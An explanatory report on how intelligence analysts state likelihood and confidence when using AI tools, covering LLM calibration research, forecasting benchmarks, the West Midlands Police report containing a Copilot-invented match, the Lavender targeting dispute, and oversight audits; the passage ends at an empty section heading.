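Suppose an analyst estimates a 70 per cent chance for each of two events in Torvia. The first is that Torvia will hold its spring exercise in April. Satellite images show that it did so in 14 of the past 20 years. The second is that the defence minister will resign by April. The only evidence for this is one informant, who heard it from the minister's driver. Both events are "likely", but the analyst should have high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second. Another report about the exercise would barely change the first estimate, but if the driver turned out to have invented the story, the second might drop to 10 per cent.

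This difference is useful to an official whose decision can wait a week, because it makes sense to look for more evidence about the minister but is pointless to look for more about the exercise. Analysts can also have high confidence in a low likelihood or an even chance. For example, if a coin has landed heads about half the time in a thousand tosses, they can be highly confident that the next toss has an even chance of heads.

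ODNI does not allow analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An official who reads "We have low confidence that the minister will probably resign" could think that the minister will probably stay. The analyst should write that the minister will probably resign, then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the claim comes from one second-hand source.

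Under ICD 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces ODNI wording in which high confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources. British analysts choose among the same three ratings using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the subject's complexity and volatility. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

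### Why an analyst cannot copy a model's score or wording

Engineers often call an image classifier's score its "confidence", which can lead an analyst to write "high confidence" beside a score of 0.90. The score is closer to a likelihood, and like a precision figure from a test, it is too high wherever launchers are rarer than in the data it was based on. Suppose half the vehicles in the training data were launchers, and a score of 0.90 was accurate there. Near the Torvian border, where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. An analyst who copied the score would report that the vehicle was "very likely" a launcher, when the correct term is "very unlikely".

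The word "likely" in an LLM's output conveys a probability only if someone has measured how often the statements the model labels "likely" turn out to be true. Researchers have studied what probabilities models assign to such words and whether the words predict correct answers.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for most of the others. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. A few models did no better than chance when turning a number into a word and then the word back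 into a number.

Analysts could fix part of this by putting the ICD 203 table in the model's instructions. Another fault, which Petridis and colleagues cite from earlier research by Belem and others, would be harder to fix. Models assigned the same phrase a higher probability when it described a statement they treated as true than one they treated as false, and the effect was much larger than in people. An LLM summarising a Torvian officer who thinks an attack "unlikely" could therefore overstate the probability the officer meant if its training data suggested an attack would happen.

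A model that uses the table perfectly may still be wrong about the world. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, listed 115 expressions of uncertainty with the numbers people give them, then checked whether those numbers predicted which of a model's answers were right. They tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, on several sets of questions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, the words were better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they were worse than chance.

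Duan and colleagues then used each model's record to assign a number to each of its words, and these numbers predicted correctness better than the human ones. An agency could do the same by recording how often the judgements a model called "likely" came true. It would have to wait for the outcomes, and a supplier's update to the model could make the numbers out of date.

### Scoring a record of judgements

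The Brier score is the usual measure of a record of probability judgements. For each judgement, the scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the stated probability, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all the judgements, and lower is better.

Suppose an analyst states ten judgements at 90 per cent and seven come true. The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the seven and 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the other three. The score is the average, 0.25. Had the analyst said 70 per cent, the squared errors would have been 0.09 and 0.49, for a score of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence, and equals the square of the gap between 90 and 70 per cent. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would also have scored 0.25.

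Ten judgements are too few to show that an analyst is overconfident, though. An analyst whose 90 per cent judgements come true nine times in ten would still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. If only 70 out of 100 came true, bad luck would be very unlikely to be the explanation.

The Brier score measures accuracy, which includes more than calibration. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score. For example, if seven of ten events happen, an analyst who gave all ten a 70 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An analyst who gave 80 per cent to the seven that happened and 20 per cent to the three that did not is underconfident, since events given 80 per cent always happened, but scores 0.04 and is far more useful. An agency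 choosing an AI tool should therefore ask for both measures.

Developers can also improve a model's Brier score more than its calibration, or the reverse. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained forecasting models with five different scoring rules, all of which in theory reward honest probabilities. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on a logarithmic rule was the best calibrated. A model's probabilities can also be corrected afterwards. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a correction based on past outcomes and human forecasts improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from 0.146 to 0.125. The human baseline was still much better, at 0.061.

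To score the accuracy of finished intelligence, someone has to convert verbal probabilities into numbers, for example by treating "likely" as 67.5 per cent, the midpoint of the US range for that term. The judgement also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) call for a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, which are enough for scoring. A statement such as "Torvia may take further steps" cannot be scored, whether an analyst or an LLM wrote it, because it has no timeframe or usable probability.

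### AI forecasters against people

AI systems built for forecasting have improved quickly. In 2024, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.096 on a public test called ForecastBench, where lower is better, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The general public scored 0.121 and the best LLMs between 0.122 and 0.136. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its developers' system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached the same conclusion about several models in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

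Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep changing. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Comparing forecasts made in different years requires a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were, and the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

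Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the teams may still differ. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more models does not by itself improve a forecast.

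In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

Contests on future events are better evidence of forecasting ability than tests on past ones, because a model's training data may already cover a past event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that a model instructed to disregard later events does not behave like one that was never trained on them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, many papers claiming that AI has beaten superforecasters used questions whose answers were already known, and many of them acknowledge that information leaked into the test. An agency that wants to know how well a model forecasts Torvian politics should record the model's forecasts before the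 events.

These results weaken the claim that AI cannot produce calibrated probabilities, but they come mostly from systems that research a question for some time before giving a probability, often using several models and special data. An ordinary LLM does nothing comparable when it writes "likely" in a summary of forty reports. An agency could run one of these forecasting systems on its main judgements and show the analyst the result. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Mantic, which builds such systems, has already worked for the British government.

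Intelligence questions also differ from contest questions. Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they act, for example whether Torvia would withdraw if the United States sent more troops to Velmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the article. The systems have probably improved since. Ellison points out that some intelligence requirements concern events with no useful precedent, which leaves an AI tool little to work from. A human analyst has the same difficulty in these cases, but may recognize it.

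Some of the better systems are also still overconfident. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen considers them close to top human forecasters but still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. He says their main advantage is that in half an hour they can do research that would take him a week.

### What British officials made of AI-enriched intelligence

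A well-calibrated probability is useful only if the reader knows how to use it. The best public study of this is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, commissioned it together with GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to make decisions about election security using results from a fictional but plausible classification system.

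The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew more led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant did not feel able to decide, explaining, "I know so little about AI". A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the models. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted corroboration from other kinds of intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. Overall, they scrutinised the AI material much more than they would other sources.

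The exercise cannot show whether that caution was justified, because it had no correct answer to measure the officials' trust against. The officials also knew researchers were watching. The fictional system was a classifier, so the findings are weak evidence of how officials would treat fluent prose from an LLM. An official who is wary of a classifier's score could still accept a well-written paragraph without question.

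Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical detail in layers. The main product should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, with performance figures and limitations available on request, perhaps in an annex. Officials should be able to get a short expert briefing before making a high-stakes decision that depends on AI. Hughes and colleagues also warn that describing a tool at length can lead readers to give it too much weight. Participants thought that in most cases it would be enough to state that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for allowing for its errors.

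To produce this statement, the analyst would first reduce the model's error rates and information about its training data to two measures, accuracy and consistency over time. The analyst would then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose a term from the yardstick and write the confidence statement.

Combining a tool's accuracy and consistency into a single rating discards useful information. A translation tool that has been right about 70 per cent of the time for five years could end up with the same rating as one whose accuracy swings between 50 and 90 per cent. The analyst can soundly use the steady tool's record to adjust a likelihood, whereas the erratic tool's record mainly reduces confidence in whatever likelihood the analyst chooses. It would be better to keep accuracy and consistency separate until the analyst has decided how each affects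 the judgement.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that an analyst who refuses to use AI fails the British requirement for comprehensive coverage if agencies can show that AI finds things other methods miss. The current UK government standards still call for assessments based on all available and relevant information, and ICD 203 has a similar requirement. It is hard to argue that an untranslated intercept in a database is not "available" if software could translate it in a minute. But analysts must consider the material, and a poor translation may not let them do that.

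The study's main recommendation was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for British analytic standards, should write guidance on communicating uncertainty from AI. The guidance would contain standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for when to mention AI. In March 2025 the British government published its explanation of uncertainty and its common standards, and neither mentions AI. No separate PHIA guidance on the subject appears to be public, although some may circulate inside government. Under the standards, analysts should record any methods they use and may refer to them in the product, so they can already disclose AI if they think it matters.

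### Whether AI use should change the stated confidence

Analysts who have used AI could lower their stated confidence, raise it, or report the AI's reliability separately. Machine translation, which agencies already use, is a good case for comparing these choices.

Suppose an agency has intercepted 400 calls between Torvian officers in a border dialect. Its linguists have time for only 20. Software translates all 400, and officers in eight of them discuss units that will "go home" by the end of March. No call mentions an attack. The analyst judges that Torvia will reduce its forces at the border by 31 March.

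The case for lowering confidence is that translation can fail without the analyst noticing. If the software mistranslates the verb in one of the eight calls, it will probably do so in all of them, so the calls are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the verb could also mean "be relieved", in which case fresh units will replace the tired ones and the force will stay the same size. The analyst thinks a reduction has an 85 per cent chance if the translation is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong, and puts the chance of a mistranslation at 20 per cent. The overall chance of a reduction is then 0.8 × 85 plus 0.2 × 40, or 76 per cent.

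So doubt about the translation affects both statements. It lowers the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely", and it lowers confidence because one correction could move the estimate to 85 or to 40. An automatic reduction for any use of AI would capture neither effect properly. It would apply equally to a tool that had passed a good test on the dialect and one that nobody had tested, and it would encourage analysts not to report their use of AI. Human linguists also make mistakes, but nobody marks down a judgement simply because a linguist translated the calls.

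The case for raising confidence is that the agency now has 400 calls instead of 20. If Torvia were preparing an attack, some of the other 392 calls should mention ammunition, fuel or leave cancelled at short notice, so the absence of such mentions is also evidence. ODNI lists the quantity of source material as something that can support confidence, and the information base is a factor in Britain's rating tool. The argument is strong if the software translates the dialect well, but much weaker if it garbles half the calls. The analyst also needs to know that the officers did not expect anyone to be listening, and better translation cannot establish that.

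Reporting the AI's reliability separately would avoid hiding a technical problem in the analyst's confidence level. The product might state that the tool translated 92 per cent of sentences correctly in tests on Torvian news broadcasts and that nobody has tested it on the dialect. An investigator could later find every judgement that depended on the tool. But officials would have to combine the reliability figure with the likelihood and the confidence level, and the Turing Institute's exercise suggests that many could not. Some officials who see 76 per cent and a warning about machine translation would also reduce the estimate again, unless the product explains that the analyst has already allowed for translation errors.

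The most sensible rule is that using AI should not by itself move confidence in either direction. The analyst should work out what AI did to the evidence, include that in both statements, and name the AI in the text only when its failure could change the judgement. ICD 203 supports this approach without mentioning AI, because it asks analysts to note the causes of uncertainty and explain how they affect the analysis. The test figures can go in an annex. For the Torvian calls, the text might read:

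> Torvia will probably reduce its forces at the border by 31 March. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on eight intercepted calls that software translated from a border dialect, and no linguist has checked the translations. We have allowed for the possibility that a verb translated as "go home" means "be relieved", which would make a reduction unlikely.

A linguist could probably settle the meaning of the verb by listening to one or two of the calls. If it means "go home", the likelihood rises to 85 per cent. If a sample of the other translations also proved sound, the analyst could then reasonably state more confidence than if the judgement had rested only on the 20 calls the linguists had time for.

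## Cases in which human review failed or was disputed

Experiments can measure how often people miss a planted error, but they show little about how an error gets past a whole organisation. Two cases from outside US intelligence analysis show more. In England, a police force included a football match that never took place in a risk report, and official inquiries have since reconstructed much of what went wrong. In Israel, intelligence officers said they had approved AI-generated targets within seconds, and the military denied that its procedures allow this.

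### The match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group had to consider whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. The group is a forum in which the city council, the police and others discuss safety at public events. West Midlands Police is not an intelligence agency, but its officers were doing a kind of intelligence analysis for the group. They gathered information from several sources, assessed a threat and advised the group, which had to act on it.

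In a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, described the police work in detail. His team had received about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The letter contains preliminary views, and in it Cooke assessed the force's performance, not whether individual officers broke conduct rules.

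The force had grounds for concern about the match. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, officers received high-confidence intelligence in early September about tension in the city, including a call among some local communities to "arm themselves". The force still planned for away fans to attend. It changed its mind after an officer held a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

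British police run large events through three levels of command. Gold sets the strategy, silver plans the tactics, and bronze commanders each handle one part of the work, such as intelligence. The silver commander briefed the safety group orally on 7 October, and Cooke found that briefing broadly accurate. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied on 10 October in a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi should receive no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the chair asked for a written report so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October. That report made the following claims, among others.

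| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in London in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own record said about 2,000 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The claim conflated several sources and stated the result as fact |
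| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
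| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

### Which errors came from AI

The West Ham match is the only one of these errors that Cooke attributes to AI. One of the force's staff told inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later confirmed the source in a letter to MPs.

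AI may also have produced some of the other claims. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, and it reports that some of the questionable material in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The committee does not specify which claims, so outsiders cannot tell which errors came from Copilot and which came from the people using it.

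At least one of the errors appears to have been human. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when describing a different match, played by Israel's national team in Paris. Guildford told MPs that the figure for Amsterdam was a "professional assumption". A recording of the meeting or the original notes might have shown what the commanders said.

The force had already assessed the official Dutch reports, which contradicted some of the false claims. They correctly recorded who went into the canal and how many officers had been hurt. Someone comparing the draft with the force's own files could have found the error about the canal, whether Copilot or a person introduced it.

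Seven of the eight claims made the disorder look worse or the fans look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the content and strength of the force's assessments, and the MPs agreed. This bias can make an AI error harder to catch. An officer who already believes a club's fans are exceptionally violent has little reason to question another alarming detail, but would probably check a claim that they had behaved well.

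### Who should have caught them

The person who ran the search had the first chance to catch the error, and could have done so in about a minute by checking a published fixture list. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said it was investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Neither Cooke nor the MPs reproduce the prompt or Copilot's answer, so it is unclear whether the answer included a link that the staff member could have opened.

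Some of the information in the report never went through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, which should have validated it, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. This was the most serious gap, because the force had people whose job was to test such claims.

Senior officers reviewed the report, which the silver commander had prepared, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. Cooke thought the recommendation to exclude away fans needed more challenge inside the force. Approval at that level is a weak check on facts when the approver sees only a finished document and assumes that others have verified it. The public findings do not indicate that the report marked any content as coming from AI, so a reader had no particular reason to check the West Ham match.

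The force had also commissioned the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review its intelligence and decision-making. The review is dated 21 October, before the force presented its written report, so the unit could not have caught errors that appeared only in that report.

The safety advisory group was the last check on the police recommendation, and the Home Affairs Committee found that it had not challenged the police enough, although events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group's members reasonably expected the police to know more about threats than they themselves did. The MPs also pointed out that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, which gave the force a chance to "further harden" its case with false claims.

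Time pressure explains only part of this. The 16 October meeting was held early at Aston Villa's request, which left less time to consult local people. But the force then had about a week to write the report, which was enough time to check a fixture, and the chair had specifically asked for "robust" information.

### Eleven weeks to establish that AI was involved

Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim had come from a Google search. He corrected this by letter on 12 January, 80 days after the group received the report.

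The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It also found that his colleagues knew by 6 January, and criticised him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Further evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him or the assistant chief constable about it. With a note in the draft or a log, the force could have answered the MPs' question at once. Under ICD 206, an American analyst would have had to cite a source for the match, and would probably have discovered while looking for the original record that none existed.

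The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, cited the denial of AI use as one of the force's misleading communications. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that she had lost confidence in the chief constable, Guildford, who retired two days later. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* explains that only the local police and crime commissioner could dismiss him, and the commissioner had not done so.

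The IOPC is investigating Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The investigation covers the people who oversaw the document as well as the person who allegedly ran the searches, which is fairer than blaming only the latter.

### Whether AI caused the ban

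The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it first appeared in the report of 24 October and the group had already advised on 16 October against selling tickets to away fans. The IOPC says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That fits the inspectorate's timeline only if the IOPC is referring to the decision to keep the ban after the second review.

AI may still have influenced the first decision through the letter of 10 October. According to Cooke, the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat that letter's errors, but the commanders would have had them in mind when choosing their recommendation. The group also heard about protests and wider disorder, some of which the force had good reason to fear. No one can say whether the group would have decided differently without Copilot. AI supplied some false evidence for a view that officers already held,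 and the force would have needed better checks even if it had not used Copilot.

### What British inspectors want changed

According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends that the College of Policing update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. Chief constables would have to ensure there are robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence products and risk assessments. New guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of the year, should tell members and event organisers to declare their use of AI and have a person verify anything it generates.

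The force says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work. A ban is simple, but the use of Copilot was apparently already unauthorised, and staff who break a ban have a reason to hide it. A duty to declare AI use is more likely to expose the next mistake, provided staff can admit to a search without automatically facing discipline. The requirement for human verification is too vague to be much use on its own, since several people handled the report before the group saw it. It should require someone to open an original source for each important claim and record which one they used.

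### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The Israeli dispute concerns target intelligence, which identifies people or places for attack, so a mistake can kill someone within hours. *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The Guardian received the accounts before publication and also reported them.

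According to these officers, the Lavender system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. It looked for features shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as belonging to the same messaging group as a known militant or changing phones often, and scored each person from 1 to 100. Commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected militant. At its height, the list of suspects held as many as 37,000 names.

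The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then approved the list for wide use. The claimed 10 per cent error rate comes from the officers' account of an internal check, and no outsider has been able to examine the data.

Someone still had to approve each target. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the groups had no women in their military wings. Other software alerted officers when a target entered his home, where the air force often struck him. The officers also said that commanders allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit and chose to strike homes, and even a perfectly accurate list would not have prevented the resulting civilian deaths.

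### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful and comply with the IDF's own further restrictions.

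The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that ranks people by their links to known militants could fit both descriptions of Lavender, depending on what "predict" means. A written rule could also have required an independent examination even if officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. The accounts disagree mainly about what reviewers did in practice. A statement of the procedure cannot settle that, and six witnesses cannot either, because they may have seen only some units or some weeks of the war.

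### What a twenty-second check could catch

If the officers' figures are right, 10 per cent of the 37,000 names, or 3,700, were wrong. If a fifth of those people were women, a share invented for this example, confirming that each target was male would have removed 740 of them. About 8 per cent of the remaining names would still have been wrong. The check could not have caught any man whom the system had wrongly linked to a militant group.

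The 10 per cent figure is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7 and 14 per cent. The rate would probably rise if commanders lowered the required score to get more targets. The measured rate also depends on how staff decided that a name was right. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they might have repeated its mistakes.

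Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in 25 days. Even 20 minutes might be too little to justify killing someone, and the intelligence would need another check just before a strike. But the shortage of time seems to have been at least partly a choice about how many people to assign and how quickly to attack. An agency that uses AI to produce names faster has to add reviewers or accept a slower pace if it wants to keep the same standard of review.

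### What later reporting added

Later in April 2024, the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk by an Israeli intelligence officer who led work on data science and AI. He described a tool that started from known members of a group and looked for similar people, and said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said that people made the decisions. The talk strengthens the evidence that Israel had such a capability, but it does not show how carefully officers checked targets after October 2023.

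The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that Israel had used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days and had then adopted an unproven system that used AI on a vast scale to find new ones. According to the newspaper, the pace of strikes made it harder to confirm that targets were legitimate. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law. The newspaper's account supports the officers' description of the time pressure but does not confirm either the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent.

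In February 2025 the Associated Press published an Israeli intelligence officer's account of two errors in the material behind such lists. In one, software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher, and the people checking the translation missed the error at first. In the other, the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be a list of pupils sitting an exam. The officer said he caught both mistakes. To find them, a reviewer would have had to read the original text or open the spreadsheet, which would be difficult in 20 seconds.

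The military told the Associated Press that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, then examine the targets independently with senior officers. This statement was more open about AI than the one it made in April 2024. Every published account of the procedure includes human approval, so the safeguard existed, but whether it worked is disputed. The test of several hundred names is known only from the officers' description. The military could settle part of the dispute, without exposing its sources, by publishing how long reviewers kept each file open, how many original items they read, and how many names they rejected.

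## Inspection from outside the agencies

An agency can have good rules on testing, checking and labelling AI and still ignore them when a deadline is close. Outsiders with security clearances have the best chance of discovering this. Inspectors in several countries have begun to examine AI, mostly asking whether agencies handled data lawfully and managed AI properly. No public review appears to have tested whether an intelligence agency's AI-assisted assessments were accurate.

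### Who can look, and at what

In the United States, 12 inspectors general oversee the 18 organisations in the intelligence community. An inspector general audits an agency and investigates complaints about it, with some independence from its managers. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community covers the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and matters that involve several agencies. The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee. Other democracies divide oversight differently.

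| Body | What it can see or demand | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Agency staff and records, including secret ones; subpoenas for records held outside government | Half-yearly summaries and some full audits, without the secret parts |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Briefings, documents and testimony, backed by subpoenas and a say over budgets | Some hearings and reports; most work takes place in private |
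| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Documents, explanations and access to systems, where agencies use intrusive powers | A yearly report, from which the prime minister can omit sensitive material |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Evidence from the agencies and the government's assessment staff, some of which ministers can withhold | Reports, after the prime minister has removed sensitive material |
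| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything the reviewed departments hold, except Cabinet confidences | A yearly report and edited versions of its reviews |
| The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | The two intelligence services' systems, files and staff | Public reports, sometimes with secret annexes; ministers respond to parliament |

To protect vital national security interests, the Director of National Intelligence can stop the intelligence community's inspector general from carrying out a review, but must explain the decision to the congressional committees.

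An oversight body's mandate matters as much as its access. Britain's commissioner checks how agencies use powers such as interception. If GCHQ had a valid warrant for the Torvian officers' calls and its software then mistranslated them, the commissioner could find that the agency had met every legal requirement. The Dutch committee also judges whether the services act lawfully. The US inspectors general and the committees of Congress have broader mandates, so they can ask whether an assessment was sound.

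The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons with the reporting behind it, and concluded in July 2004 that most of the major key judgements were overstated or not supported by that reporting. A review of an AI-assisted assessment would need to make the same comparison and also examine the model's inputs and outputs.

### What American inspectors have found

Congress ordered a round of AI audits in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which became law in December 2022. The act's stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI. It made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for policies on acquiring and using AI, consistent with ODNI's ethics documents. Each agency had to name a senior official to lead on AI and send Congress a report on its AI efforts by 21 June 2023.

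Inspectors general then had until December 2024 to audit their agencies' efforts to improve collection and analysis with AI, the agencies' compliance with the act, and any barriers to faster adoption. They also had to compare those efforts with ODNI's guidance on the evaluation and reliable use of AI. But the act did not tell them to check finished products against the evidence.

The audits mostly describe agencies that had barely started integrating AI. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found in *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) that the department's intelligence office had met one of 13 requirements. The office could not meet 11 of the others until the Director of National Intelligence acted, and the last was a report to Congress that was more than a year late. Managers accepted all three recommendations, which covered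 finishing that report, funding AI and training officials. The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI to inspect, according to the Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

The Department of Justice OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 15 provisions, ten of which depended on ODNI. Neither agency had sent Congress its report by September 2024. The FBI had set up an ethics council that votes on each proposed use of AI once it moves beyond research. The Drug Enforcement Administration's small intelligence office used one AI tool, built and vetted by another intelligence agency, to sort and summarise foreign reporting on drugs.

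The auditors relied on interviews, policies and the answers the agencies had given ODNI. Auditors can use these sources to confirm that an ethics council exists, but not to establish that a summary left out a caveat. They found that the drug agency's office produced about 800 intelligence products a month without automation, and recommended that it look for ways to use AI. Four of the audit's five recommendations were still open at the end of March 2025, according to the Department of Justice OIG.

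The National Security Agency (NSA) probably has far more AI to inspect, but the public has learned very little from its inspector general's audit. The NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) devotes one sentence to the finding that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI. The agency agreed with the recommendations, but the summary does not list them. The inspector general also named analytic integrity in intelligence reporting as an emerging priority, but did not connect it to AI. In August 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence. The Debrief reports that the office later terminated that review and announced another.

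The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) said auditors had found barriers preventing faster adoption of AI at ODNI. The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) credited the office's work with Congress on this subject for several new AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 authorization act. The office had 12 projects under way in March 2026. None of those it described was about AI, but it did not disclose the subject of one sensitive inspection.

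The audits were useful because they showed Congress that agencies were waiting for ODNI to write policy. ODNI signed ICD 505 in January 2025, about a month after the Energy and Justice audits. But Congress had mainly asked why agencies were not adopting AI faster. A more useful question now would be how reliable the analytic products are, since the CIA plans to put AI co-workers into all its analytic platforms.

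### Reviews in other countries

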